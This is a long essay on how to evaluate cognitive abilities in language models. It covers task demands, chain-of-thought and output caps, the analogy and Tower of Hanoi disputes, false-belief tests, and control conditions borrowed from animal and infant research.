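Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say its name. Tests that require speech therefore underestimate the youngest children most. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted the same pattern for small models. They tested 13 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. For number analogies and trick questions, they compared open-ended answers with multiple choice. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model for an answer with directly measuring the probabilities it gave to words.

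The less demanding method usually produced better results, and the gap was larger in smaller models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for analogies (p = .009), word prediction (p = .005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = .046). It wasn't significant for the trick questions, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. For example, if a chair and a coat together cost $13 and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, although $3 comes to mind first. When Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on analogies and word prediction at ten points in its training, the less demanding methods revealed the abilities earlier.

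Part of this evidence is weak because guessing helps with a choice but hardly at all with a free answer. Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two for analogies and trick questions in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. A model with no ability might guess 50% of two-way choices correctly and 1% of free answers, which gives a gap of 0 − (−4.6) = 4.6. A strong model that scores 90% and 80% has a gap of 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.8. The gap would shrink with size even if the small models had no hidden ability. The grammar comparison doesn't have this problem, since guessing yields 50% under both methods, but its result was the least certain. The word-prediction result is stronger, though base models are trained specifically to predict words.

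Researchers can check more directly whether a model has misunderstood a test's instructions. In the n-back task, a standard test of working memory, people see a series of letters and compare each one with the letter *n* places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) describes models that did well with one step back and badly with two or three. Limited memory could explain these low scores, but so could misunderstanding the task. To see which task each model was doing, the researchers compared the probabilities of continuations that would be correct for one, two or three steps back. They concluded that the weakest model hadn't understood the task, so its score wasn't evidence of a limit on its memory.

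### What newer models do

Direct measurement no longer has a general advantage. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared the two methods on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, using about a thousand minimal pairs. Direct measurement was more accurate for models below 70 billion parameters, while asking the model was more accurate from 70 billion upwards. This fits the idea that asking adds a demand that large models can meet.

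However, the two methods often gave different answers for the same pair. Song and colleagues found a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also found no sign that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. A model's answers about grammar may therefore draw on something other than what it uses to produce sentences, in which case asking isn't just a noisier way of measuring the same knowledge. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the second finding is a null result and that other models might behave differently.

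Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, extended the comparison to 17 models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. He tested whether they had learned where stress belongs in a sentence. For example, if someone asks whom Phil gave a book to, the answer should stress the recipient, not the book. His 282 minimal pairs marked stress with capitals, bold type and similar devices. All 17 models beat chance by direct measurement. When the models had to choose between the sentences, small ones did worse, but some larger ones did much better, and Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3%.

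Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely produce bold type or capitals spontaneously, so both sentences in a pair are improbable as outputs, which blurs the difference between them. A model that only has to choose reads the odd formatting instead of producing it. If this is right, even odder formatting should harm direct measurement more than choosing. To test this, he replaced the capitals and bold type with random strings of symbols. Accuracy fell under both methods, but it fell less for choosing, even after he adjusted for the different starting scores. Choosing was significantly better in twelve cases, up from five.

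So direct measurement has its own auxiliary factor, because a sentence can be improbable for reasons unrelated to grammar. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested scalar inference, such as the step from "some" to "not all", also reports lower accuracy for direct measurement than for questions in nearly all the models tested. But the study counted every answer of "true" as correct, so a model that tends to agree would also score well, and Dentella had found such a tendency. How best to test instruction-tuned models on minimal pairs "remains a topic of debate", according to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), a collection of such pairs in many languages.

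Researchers could instead ignore the output and look at the model's internal states. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to tell good sentences from bad ones by the activity they cause inside a model. The classifier averaged 97% on syntax across three small models and their chat versions, compared with 56.1% when the researchers asked the models. They treat the internal score as the better guide to competence.

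That seems too generous. They trained the classifier on labelled sentences, and the labels helped it find the distinction that the models were supposed to draw. They corrected for how well a classifier can do with random numbers in place of a model's activity, but this only shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it or can use it.

### Limits on computation

Extra time and resources can help language models that write out their work. Katzir thought they couldn't help a language model, which was a reasonable view of models that answer straight away.

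A transformer goes through a fixed number of processing steps for each token it produces. Suppose a question describes a ball under one of three cups, followed by twenty swaps, and the model has to name the final cup immediately. It must do all the tracking within the computation for one word. Writing down the ball's position after each swap gives the model more computation with every token and lets it read its earlier notes. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that transformers can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that writing intermediate tokens extends what they can compute.

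With reasoning models, developers and evaluators can often set how many tokens a model may use before it answers. Niklas Muennighoff and his co-workers found in 2025 that a larger allowance raised scores on hard mathematics and science problems. The model and the problems stayed the same, so a failure with a small allowance was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve them. (An experimental model that repeats its computation internally, without writing anything, improved in a similar way.)

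A cap on output can prevent a model from giving an answer. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) reports that three Qwen models with capped output gave a usable answer in only 398 of 450 runs on mathematics problems. With the same cap, they did so in all 450 runs on a second benchmark. Five runs by DeepSeek models on the mathematics problems also hit the cap, but a larger budget resolved all five. If an evaluator marks missing answers as wrong, the score partly reflects the cap.

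More text doesn't always improve performance, though. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models did worse than smaller ones on 7.7% of benchmark problems under standard prompts, and telling the models to be brief reversed the order. The standard prompts had hidden the larger models' ability, which is the opposite of Hu and Frank's pattern.

Whether an evaluator should allow a chain of thought depends on what the test is for. A model needs to be allowed written steps if the test is meant to show whether it can solve an equation. But written steps spoil a test of how much the model can hold without notes, as pencil and paper would in the digit span test. A failure without a chain of thought is still informative for anyone who plans to use the model without one, and an evaluator can report it as a measure of what the model can do in a single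 pass.

### Interference between mechanisms

A network may also contain one mechanism that solves a problem and another that interferes with its output. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of small transformers that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 6 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. During training, such a network first memorises the sums it sees. It then forms a general method, but for a while it still does badly on new sums because the memorised answers continue to affect its output. Neel Nanda and his co-workers examined the network's internal workings and found that its score improves once training has removed the memorised part. Later research found that fully trained networks can also contain several methods for the same sums, and these methods may interfere with each other.

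This is good evidence that interference happens, but it comes from tiny networks that do a single task, and such a conflict would be much harder to trace in a large language model. The example also makes competence seem less useful as a concept. If another method always overrides a network's correct one, the network still has the competence, in the sense that it could succeed under better conditions, but a person who needs the sum gets the wrong answer.

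### The dispute over letter-string analogies

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including letter-string problems like this one. They took this as a sign that analogical reasoning had emerged in a system trained only on text.

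The ordinary alphabet appears everywhere in that text, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) tested this by giving GPT-3 a randomly ordered alphabet, which was spelled out in the prompt. Some problems also skipped a letter, so the answer was two places further on instead of one. Hodel and West argued that the order of the alphabet shouldn't matter if GPT-3 could reason by analogy in general. They found that it did matter, and concluded that the evidence might not support the original claim.

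Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied the problem more systematically by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet out of place or replacing the letters with symbols. They gave the problems to people and to several GPT models. The models did worse on the altered alphabets, and people coped better. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets by asking which letter came directly after or before a given one. The models mostly got this right, so their mistakes on the analogies looked like failures of reasoning.

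In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first results with a different explanation. They argued that problems in an unfamiliar alphabet require counting positions, and that language models are bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, which allowed it to count reliably, it solved the problems at roughly the human level. Without code it did significantly worse, as in the critics' experiments.

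The code result is strong evidence that GPT-4's failure wasn't simply a failure to see the analogy. The program counted places in the alphabet, but GPT-4 specified what to count. The counting explanation doesn't account for everything, however. Lewis and Mitchell's check suggests that the models could find the next letter, so counting shouldn't have been much of an obstacle in problems that require only that. The check didn't test the skill needed for problems that require a letter two places on.

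Running code also gives a model extra steps and a reliable place to store results, so it may have helped with more than counting. A cleaner test would be to number the letters in the prompt, which would remove the need to count without giving the model the rule or any other help. If counting is the obstacle, scores should rise on problems that require it and stay about the same on the rest.

There is also disagreement about what analogical reasoning includes. People have to keep track of places in the new alphabet too, usually by looking back at it. Someone who thinks analogy is mainly about applying a rule to unfamiliar material will therefore see counting as part of the ability when the rule is about positions. Webb and his co-authors think analogy is mainly about finding the rule. GPT-4's scores can't show which definition is right.

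### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

A similar argument began in June 2025 over puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, which they chose because they could make them harder in small steps without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long deliberation, for example DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and gave both the same total computation.

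The models without deliberation did better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds failed on hard puzzles no matter how much computation they had. Many readers took this as evidence that the models only appeared to reason.

Critics objected that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of characters have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible for some combinations of group size and boat size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that the experiments included such cases. Failing an impossible puzzle is no evidence about a model's ability, so those items have to be excluded.

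The other objection was that the models ran out of room to write their answers. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and fifteen need 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the fifteen-disk solution would take over 300,000 tokens, more than many models could write in one answer, so failure at that size is uninformative. But the ten-disk solution would take only about 10,000 tokens, so a limit on output can't easily explain failures there. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* describes how the models wrote less once the puzzles became too hard, which also fits poorly with this objection, because a model that hits a cap should write right up to it. The models might instead have learned in training to cut long lists short, which an evaluator could check by reading the answers. Comparing the models at equal computation doesn't settle the matter either, because Shojaee and colleagues made that comparison over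 repeated attempts, and more attempts don't make room for a longer answer.

A third explanation is that small errors add up. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) analyses the same puzzles by solution length and how errors compound. If each move is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect solution with *L* moves is *p* to the power of *L*. With *p* at 99.9%, a model would solve a puzzle with seven disks (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and twelve disks (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden collapse of reasoning, even though the model is equally accurate on every move.

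The Checkers Jumping puzzle needs (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, so with ten checkers on each side it takes 120. If length were all that mattered, a model should do about as well on it as on the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles* predicts that other properties matter too, such as how many moves are possible at each point. An evaluator could also show the model a position from the middle of a long solution and ask only for the next move, which would still require planning but not a long answer. Asking for a program that prints all the moves would also avoid the long answer, but the standard program is a textbook exercise, so a model might just recall it.

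Even if errors do add up in this way, whether they are auxiliary depends on what the test is meant to measure. They are auxiliary to finding the method, but a model that slips once in a thousand moves lacks the ability to carry out a long procedure without supervision. The dispute doesn't settle what current models can do, because the models involved date from early 2025 or before.

### Can any failure be excused?

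If defenders of AI systems can attribute a failure to a prompt, a token limit or a hidden mechanism, it seems they never have to admit that a system lacks an ability. By the same reasoning, someone could claim that a pocket calculator understands French but has no good way to show it. Hu and Frank concede that their idea of a task demand is informal, which makes it easy to invent a new demand after each disappointing result.

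Millière and Rathkopf count a factor as auxiliary if the failure comes from parts of the system other than those that produce its successes. The most direct way to check is to examine the model's internals. This is sound in principle, but few evaluators can do it, least of all with commercial models whose internals are secret. OpenAI withdrew some access even to output probabilities two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

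Evaluators can still test an excuse by what it predicts. Whoever proposes an auxiliary factor should say in advance which change to the test will restore performance, and the change must not supply the answer or the ability itself. Pasternak made such a prediction with his random symbols. His explanation would have been weakened if scores had fallen as much for choosing as for direct measurement. Webb and his co-authors could also have been proved wrong, since GPT-4 might have kept failing with code. Someone who claims that a calculator knows French can't name any change that would reveal the ability, other than building in a dictionary.

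The ban on supplying the ability is harder to apply, because it depends on how one defines the ability. A useful check is to make the same change for a system that certainly lacks it. If a model with random parameters also improves when it may choose between two answers, the improvement comes from guessing. Worked examples are a borderline case. They may clarify an instruction, or they may teach the skill on the spot. (Studies that gave people instructions and practice but tested models without any raise the same issue from the other side.)

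The size of the problems a model fails also matters, because a model limited by capacity should still solve small ones. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that several recent models returned neatly formatted but wrong numbers with loads as small as four, and attributes this to the format of the task rather than to capacity. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 failed one of its tasks at four objects, although they did better on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, than their counting capacity predicted. It is implausible that four objects exceed the capacity of such models. But ruling out a capacity limit doesn't show that the models have the ability, which would require them to succeed in another format.

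Repeated failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability when other explanations for them have been tested and rejected. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. In an awkward format, a model with the ability would fail 40% of the time and one without it 95%. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 30%. The evaluator then removes the awkward feature, and now a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time. If the model fails again, and the two failures are otherwise independent, the probability drops to about 2%. These numbers are made up, and real evaluators rarely know them, but the example shows why one failure in a good format can be stronger evidence than several in a bad one.

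Somebody could run this test for the three reversed digits in an afternoon. If the *CogBattery* models misunderstood the instruction, clearer wording should bring their scores close to those for forward lists. If the problem is how the digits are split into tokens, putting spaces between them should help. The same models would have to take the test with and without each change. If neither change helped, it would be fair to say that they are bad at reversing digits.

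## When does passing a test show that a system has an ability?

Passing a test is good evidence of an ability only if systems without the ability would rarely pass it. Suppose the *CogBattery* models began to reverse three digits correctly once somebody put spaces between the digits. The models might be able to reverse lists, or they might have memorised the answers, since there are only 1,000 lists of three digits.

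A system can pass a test without having the ability in several ways. One is contamination, where test questions appear in the training data. This happens rather often, according to Melanie Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2026). Even if a model hasn't seen the exact question, it can piece together an answer from similar ones, which the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. A model can also use a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test but not in general. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice test is usually correct, a model can score well without understanding the questions. The format may also give the answer away, as in the digit span test that showed the right string among the options.

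### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify the composers of musical pieces, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Some observers suspected a hoax, but Hans could answer even when his trainer was away. A German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine.

In 1907, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst worked out how Hans, a horse that seemed to calculate, was tapping out correct answers. Pfungst tried questioners who didn't know the answer, and he kept Hans from seeing the questioner's face. Neither change should matter to a horse that can calculate, but Hans failed both times. Hans had been watching for slight, involuntary changes in people's expressions that told him when to stop tapping. Pfungst couldn't suppress his own even when he tried.

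Researchers call such changes control conditions, which are versions of a test for which rival explanations predict different results. Sending the trainer away was also a control, but it could only rule out signals from the trainer. The wide range of subjects made Hans more impressive but didn't make the evidence much stronger, because someone who knew the answer was always standing in front of him.

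Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe a similar case in AI. Image-recognition networks sometimes identify objects more accurately than people do, but their accuracy collapses when an image is changed in ways people can't see. The networks mostly rely on textures and other surface features, which are a good guide in ordinary photographs.

### The false-belief task

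Much of the argument about what a pass means has concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced its best-known test, the false-belief task, in 1983. In a common version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box before Sally comes back. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket seems to understand that Sally's belief differs from the facts. Children usually begin to pass between four and six. In another version, somebody finds a crayon box that holds sweets, and the child has to say what this person thinks is inside.

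In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of both kinds to several language models and reported that the best, a version of GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-olds. He argued that either such models have a theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people, and he preferred to trust the tests. For his 2024 study, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models couldn't rely on memory (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-olds do.

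Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had any reason for the false belief. In one original, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly gave 98% to the basket as where John thinks the cat is. Ullman's changes made both answers wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave them.

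| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's wrong answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Chocolate | 98% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam that it's popcorn | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Both containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% |
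| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | First container | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% |

Ullman thinks a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 and then fails at 213 × 261, we shouldn't say it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because the failure suggests it memorised the small products. But many people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. A failure is evidence against a general method only if the new case isn't harder in some other way. Ullman's question about Mark meets this condition because saying what Mark thinks is no harder than saying what John thinks. GPT-3.5 may just have learned that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

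The other changes are more open to dispute. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that all eight came from two of Kosinski's 40 tasks. Ullman also didn't test people on them. Small details of the text affected the results too. When the story about the transparent bag ended with what Sam loves eating instead of what she believes, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, at 58%. In an earlier draft, Ullman reported that it favoured chocolate in this version too, apparently because he had typed a double space.

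Keller and Eisenmann describe a later study, from 2025, in which Pi and colleagues found that models got many of the altered stories right once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies. On this reading, the models had lacked knowledge about bags, not about beliefs. But Ullman treats understanding how what people can see affects what they believe as a basic part of theory of mind, one that even young children have. If he is right, the extra text supplied part of the ability that the test was meant to measure.

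### Models that favour one answer

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both got nearly everything right on false beliefs. Their results differed more on the faux pas test, in which somebody in a story says something hurtful without realising it and the test-taker has to recognise that the speaker didn't know. LLaMA2 did better than people on this test, while the GPT models struggled.

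When the researchers then varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, LLaMA2's advantage proved illusory. The model may just have tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, which is correct whenever a story contains a real faux pas. The GPT models scored low because they were extremely cautious about committing to a conclusion, not because they failed to make the inference. The original test's ranking of the models was therefore misleading.

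Strachan and colleagues drew on published tests, which were probably in GPT-4's training data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by writing new questions for *ToMBench*. GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall, compared with 86.1% for people, but it did better than people on the false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the pattern these stories share, in which one person moves something without another knowing. A model can't recall a newly written story, but it can still use a shortcut that works for every story of the same type.

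One remedy is to include similar stories in which the character's belief is true. The ParaphrasedToMi benchmark does this, and de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reproduce results on it that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. These are some of the scores for OpenAI models:

| Model | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Average |
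|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% | 68% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64% |

Both o1-preview and o3-mini tended to answer as if people were mistaken. A system that always did this would score 100% on false-belief stories and 0% on true-belief stories. o1-preview would therefore appear to have mastered the task to anyone who saw only its false-belief scores. With more computation, o3-mini got nearly all the false-belief stories right and most of the true-belief stories wrong, so its average stayed the same.

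### Altered stories and newer models

By 2026, Ullman's stories had been public for three years, so de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven alterations, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. A correct answer with sound reasoning earned one point and a near miss earned half a point. The four models scored between 9 and 10 points out of 14 when they could write out their reasoning, and Claude scored 7 when it could not.

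Most of the lost points came from two changes to the story about the moved object, which made the containers transparent or put the object on them instead of in them. GPT-5 earned two half points on these four stories, and the other models earned nothing. In its reasoning, Claude called one of the stories a "classic false belief task" and then gave the classic answer, although the object, a flower, was in plain view.

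This looks like pattern recognition, but de Haan and colleagues suggest that the change may be trivial only for someone who can picture the room, while a model has to work out from the words that a person coming in would see the object. The models mostly passed the stories about a transparent package. Ullman's version of that story includes a statement that you can see what is inside, whereas readers of the glass chest story have to infer it. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a sentence saying that the flower is visible from the door. If models still named the old place, difficulty picturing the room couldn't be the reason.

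The evaluator should also give these stories to people, which de Haan and colleagues didn't do. Some people might well answer that a person returning from school goes straight to where he left his flower. The results come from 2025 models, and two stories per alteration are enough to show that such failures exist but too few to show how common they are.

### Predicting a belief and acting on it

In these tests, a system has to say what a character thinks or will do, but people mostly use theory of mind to decide what to do themselves. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they don't test this use. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) discuss this as a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. Someone who predicts that an opponent will play rock and then plays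 scissors has only the literal kind. Riemer and colleagues found that models did much worse when they had to apply their theory of mind in a repeated game.

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game to test this. A model reads about players who enter and leave a room while others put objects into containers or move them. It then learns which player will have to name a container's contents to score a point. Before that player answers, the model can pass, or give up half a point to tell a player something or ask a player something. It should inform a teammate whose belief is out of date, but pass if the teammate is already right. Ackerman balanced the stories so that always choosing the same action would be correct half the time.

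Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. When he asked some of the more successful models in words what the teammate falsely believed, 99.7% of their answers were right, but only 64.3% of their actions were right in the matching part of the game. When he replaced the story with a list of who knew what, the share of correct actions rose to 97.4%, so the models could follow the rules. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

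The gap between 99.7% and 64.3% probably exaggerates the difference between predicting and acting. The verbal question was about a false belief, so a model that always expected beliefs to be out of date would have answered correctly. In the game, some teammates had true beliefs, and models without written reasoning often paid to tell those teammates what they already knew. On the simpler question of whether the teammate knew what was in the container, the figures were much closer, at 95.0% in words and 89.3% in action.

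Ackerman's best evidence is the pattern of errors. If a model tracks beliefs, extra belief changes should make the game harder, while extra events that change nobody's beliefs should make little difference. The models that succeeded without written reasoning showed this pattern. They still failed when they had to notice that they had left the room themselves and might have missed something, so their success at tracking other players' beliefs didn't extend to their own.

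In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the test-taker has to act so that someone else comes to hold a certain belief. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs as for true ones. At that ratio, a 90% success rate for true beliefs would mean about 59% for false ones. People also found it harder to create false beliefs. This similarity is only weak evidence that the model and people work in the same way, because creating a false belief may take more planning whatever the method.

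### Methods from research on animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants can't ask their subjects how they solved a problem, and have long had to deal with rival explanations. Mitchell draws six principles from their work. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human traits in nonhumans, and design controls to test alternatives to any explanation, including their own. They should vary the test items, investigate how the system arrives at its answers and distinguish performance from competence. They should also analyse errors and publish negative results.

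Mitchell's main example is a long dispute about whether infants prefer those who help others. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down, and nearly all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024, 37 laboratories repeated the original experiment with many more infants and found no significant preference.

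Exchanges of this length are rare in AI, partly because new systems soon replace the ones being tested. Ullman complains that by the time somebody has shown that a system lacks an ability, there is a new system and a new claim.

Comparative psychologists have also been too quick to conclude that animals lack an ability. Voudouris and colleagues describe early studies in which a researcher hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs often failed to find it, which suggested that they couldn't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container was distracting them, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

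Some animal researchers follow Morgan's Canon, the rule of explaining behaviour by a simpler mental process where possible. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that Kosinski included control trials but want researchers to test further alternative explanations, such as learned associations. They also admit that the canon may lack justification. The canon is especially hard to apply to language models, because memorising thousands of stories isn't obviously simpler than keeping track of two people's beliefs.

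Transitive inference, concluding that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C, is a good example of a test with a built-in control. Rane and colleagues chose it as their case study for applying principles of animal cognition to language models. In a typical animal experiment, researchers reward the animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. They then offer it a new pair, B and D. Each of these brought a reward in one training pair and not in the other, so an animal that only remembers how often each one brought a reward has no reason to prefer B. Choosing A over E would show little, because A always brought a reward and E never did.

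Testing a language model requires further controls, because a model that reads the pairs in order can choose B over D just because B came first. Shuffling the statements would prevent this, and made-up names would keep the model from using alphabetical order.

### Controls for a false-belief test

An evaluator can treat the false-belief task the same way. In an invented story, Ines puts a stapler in a blue tin and leaves the room, and Tom moves it to a red tin. The model has to predict where Ines will look first for the stapler. The table shows the answer each of four strategies would produce for this story and three variations.

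| Story | Track beliefs | Name the first place | Name the real place | Name the place where it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines is away when Tom moves it | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Ines watches Tom move it | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Ines is away; Tom moves it and then puts it back | Blue | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Ines is away; where will Tom look? | Red | Blue | Red | Blue |

Three of the strategies give the right answer to the ordinary story, but each produces a different pattern over the whole set. The total score can still mislead, because a system that always names the real place gets three out of four. A better rule gives credit only when all four answers are right, which a guesser would manage once in 16 attempts. FANToM, a benchmark about conversations that some characters miss, has a similarly strict rule. In results reproduced by de Haan and colleagues, o1-preview got every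 question right for 44.4% of its stories and GPT-4o for 11.1%.

The evaluator then writes parallel forms, which are sets with the same structure but different people, objects and places. She swaps the two colours in half of them, in case a model prefers one. A model that does well with Sally and Anne but badly with the new sets is probably relying on memory. She should also give the stories to people to check that they are clear, and keep some sets private because developers could train models on published ones. For this reason, Ullman apologises in a footnote for publishing his own alterations.

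A researcher should also write down in advance which errors each explanation predicts. Mitchell mentions a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unlikely text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent. One would expect this from a system that relies on familiar text, but not from one that applies a general procedure. In the false-belief test, the researcher could compare results when the correct answer is that the stapler is in a tin with results when it is in a teapot, which is a less likely answer.

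### Right answers from unintended rules

Mitchell's group asked test-takers to state the rule they used to solve each puzzle, as well as give their answer. The puzzles came from ConceptARC, a simpler version of the abstract visual puzzles in ARC. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle is about one basic concept, such as inside and outside.

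Researchers tested people and three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini) on grid puzzles. When the models produced a correct grid from a text version of the puzzle, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that didn't fit the examples, or one that fitted them without using the intended concept. The text version represents each colour by a number. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini based its rule on these numbers, which someone looking at colours couldn't have done.

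A model may not have used the rule it states. Mitchell argues that the models probably did, because their stated rules almost always matched the grids they produced, including the wrong ones. But the rules would also match if a model made them up afterwards to fit its grids. An evaluator could check by changing which number stands for each colour. A model that relies on orientation should produce the same pattern as before, while one that relies on the size of the numbers should often fail.

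When the group presented the puzzles as images, the models did badly, but they sometimes stated the intended rule and then got something like the grid size wrong. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' abstract reasoning ability in the text version and sometimes understated it in the visual one.

### When does a different method matter?

A system can have an ability without working as people do. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for treating any substantial difference from the human method as evidence that a system lacks real competence, however well it performs. They give the example of a model that can add using a general procedure it has learned, even though the procedure differs from the one people use. A model that looks up every sum in a giant table can't add, because it has no way to deal with a sum that isn't in the table. Such a table would need a million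 entries to cover all pairs of numbers below 1,000, and 10²⁰ to cover all pairs of numbers with up to ten digits.

One objection is that people are the right standard, because human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement. If an ability requires a brain by definition, no computer can have it, and testing one for it is pointless.

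Ullman holds that a theory-of-mind test can be valid for children even if a model that passes it has no theory of mind. He also believes that machines could in principle have any human mental ability, so his position is less chauvinist than it may seem. He argues that people judge behaviour partly by what produced it. We can ignore a recorded voice that wishes us a nice day whenever a sensor detects movement, for example, although ignoring a person would be rude. Researchers already know a good deal about children, including that children have encountered far less language than a model has, so they can reasonably infer a general ability from how a child does on a few stories. A model has to pass a wider range of tests to support the same conclusion.

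A different method matters when it would give different results in new cases, and a test has to include those cases to reveal the difference. Clever Hans's method worked for sums, clocks and music, and testing him on more subjects would only have added to his successes. It failed when nobody present knew the answer. Similarly, more stories about people who miss something can't distinguish a model that tracks beliefs from one that always expects people to be wrong, because both would give the same answers.

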